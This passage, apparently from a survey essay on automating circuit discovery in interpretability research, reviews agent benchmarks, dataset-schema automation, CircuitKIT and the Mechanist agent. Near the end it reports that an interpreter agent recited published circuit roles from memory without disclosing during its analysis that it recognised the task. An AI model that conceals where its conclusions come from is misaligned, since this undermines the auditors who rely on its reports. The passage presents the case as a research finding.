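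People could also name a circuit after finding it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this, using 84 small transformers built to carry out short programs for jobs such as counting or sorting. An agent, here a language model that runs experiments and revises its hypotheses, received a circuit and five input-output examples, but no description of the task. The best agent described 83% of the tasks correctly. Its descriptions of individual components were less reliable, with an average score of 0.59 out of 1.

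This is encouraging evidence that a circuit can be found before its task is named. But the circuits averaged fewer than two components, and each task had a short, exact description because someone had written it as a program. Circuits in language models can have hundreds of connections, and there may be no short phrase for what they do. The agents also relied on human knowledge to write their descriptions, as people would.

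### Letting people specify and the system search

Kumar and Garrabrant's answer to the difficulty of specifying tasks is to turn useful tasks into human-independent ones, "either solely by humans or by systems that do not model humans". In circuit discovery, a person could write the specification and leave only the search to the system. For IOI, it might read:

1. Choose two different tokens, a and b, from the list N.
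2. Put a, b and b into the three slots of a given token sequence to make the clean prompt, and a, b and a to make the corrupted prompt.
3. Find a small circuit that preserves the logit of a minus the logit of b.

N would be a list of names, but the system would receive it as a list of numbers. It would learn that somebody cares about these tokens and this sequence, an example of the small leak Kumar and Garrabrant describe. It would receive no information about what the tokens mean or what kind of explanation would please the researchers.

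This division of labour already exists in ordinary circuit discovery. It leaves people with the slow part of the work and limits them to finding circuits for tasks that occur to them. They may also specify a task wrongly, for instance by leaving out prompts on which the model uses another mechanism.

Formal specifications are also less practical for more human behaviours. Nobody can write a short rule that generates every sycophantic answer, so researchers would have to supply labelled examples. A fixed search algorithm can use these labels without learning from them, but a learning system could learn to model human judgement from thousands of them, and the interpreter is meant to have no such model.

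A better arrangement would combine the two approaches. The system would propose unnamed circuits, along with the passages and edits that reveal them, and people would decide which ones deserve a name and further tests. People would supply knowledge the system lacks, and the system could still find mechanisms nobody had thought of. To keep the audit independent, developers would have to prevent those human decisions from influencing the search.

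### Automation that keeps the human model

Most recent automation instead has a language model make the choices a person used to make. An early example is the dataset schema of Haklay and colleagues, which divides each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, although they differ in length. A search can then treat token positions separately. If it instead adds scores across positions, positive and negative scores can cancel. On IOI, this cancellation changed 17% of the connections ranked in the top 1%, compared with about 4% from resampling the data.

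Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, writes three schemas from different samples of the dataset and merges them into one. If the merged schema fits fewer than 80% of the sampled prompts, the model starts again. Otherwise, it applies the schema to every prompt, and the run succeeds if at least 90% of the prompts have all their tokens covered and their spans in the right order. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on schemas written by people, and slightly more faithful on IOI in Llama-3-8B.

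These results depended partly on information from the model under study. When Claude saw only the text of the year-span prompts, it put all four digits of the start year into one span. When it also saw which tokens most influenced the output, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human schema did. Computing the influence scores requires no human model, so a program without one might find useful divisions, though it would not produce readable labels. People still supplied the tasks and metrics and chose what to substitute for ablated values.

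CircuitKIT automates a later step. Its user can name a public dataset, and the software works out which columns contain questions and answers. It can create corrupted prompts by swapping names and places, replacing a word with another of the same part of speech, or parsing a sentence and reversing who does what to whom.

If there is no suitable contrast, CircuitKIT can use a search method that doesn't need one. Its tools for recognising names and parts of speech have learned from human language, but they are far from a model of what people want or approve of. In terms of the IOI table, CircuitKIT mostly supplies knowledge of language, and the person who picks the dataset supplies the rest. Seth and colleagues designed CircuitKIT for cases where the user's own data defines the behaviour.

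Newer agents make more of the experimental choices themselves. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese or tax filing, and has to find the sparse autoencoder feature that best represents it among 131,072 candidates. The agent writes its own contrasting texts. For Portuguese, a good contrast includes English texts about Portuguese, which help distinguish features that respond to the language from those that respond to the topic. The best agent's features scored 92.91 out of 100 for separating the concept from such contrasts, close to the 98.92 for features chosen by experts. For steering the model towards the concept, the best agent's features scored only 31.47, against 57.75 for the experts' features. The agents often misread their measurements and had trouble separating a concept from its format. An agent can therefore design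 a sensible contrast and still choose a feature that has little influence on what the model writes.

The system in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, finds features itself as well as explaining ones that people give it. An agent generates sets of prompts, maps which prompts produce similar activations, and retrieves candidate features from the map. It chooses among the candidates partly by how well they separate the prompts statistically and partly by their semantic coherence. Only the judgment of semantic coherence needs a human model.

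Mechanist, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanist*), comes closest to choosing its own tasks. A person describes a topic, and the system proposes hypotheses, chooses the data, methods and metrics, runs the experiments and revises its ideas. It draws on 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms and a database of 43 million papers, including work on human behaviour and neuroscience. People set the objectives and the criteria for success.

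One of Mechanist's projects concerned beliefs. A model may have learned that the final of the 2026 football World Cup is in New Jersey and then be given a prompt saying that James believes it is in Los Angeles. Mechanist defined separate tasks for asking where the final is and asking what James believes. In Pythia-1B, switching off one attention head cut accuracy on James's belief from 0.86 to 0.34, while switching off a different set of heads cut accuracy on the fact itself from 0.78 to 0.21. A search without a human model might detect that changing "Los Angeles" affects some answers and not others, but it would have no basis for treating one pattern as knowledge and the other as somebody's mistaken belief. Mechanist could define the tasks because it is built on a model that has learned how people talk about beliefs.

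Work on interpretability agents by Haklay and colleagues shows a drawback of relying on such models. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 a task and its circuit, and asked it to explain each component. The agent designed some sensible experiments, such as replacing the people in IOI prompts with a company and a client to test whether a head responds to sentence structure or to human giving. But when the researchers asked Claude about IOI without letting it run experiments, it listed individual heads and their published roles from memory. It hadn't said during the analysis that it recognised the task.

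The agent's accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced more than 70% of the experimental signal with noise, so memory did not explain everything. At lower noise levels, accuracy hardly changed, which could mean either that the agent recovered the signal or that it relied on what it remembered. This is an example of the audit problem that Kumar and Garrabrant describe. If an agent has read researchers' conclusions about a circuit, its agreement with them is weak evidence that they were right. If a search that had never had access to the literature found the same heads, that would be much stronger evidence.
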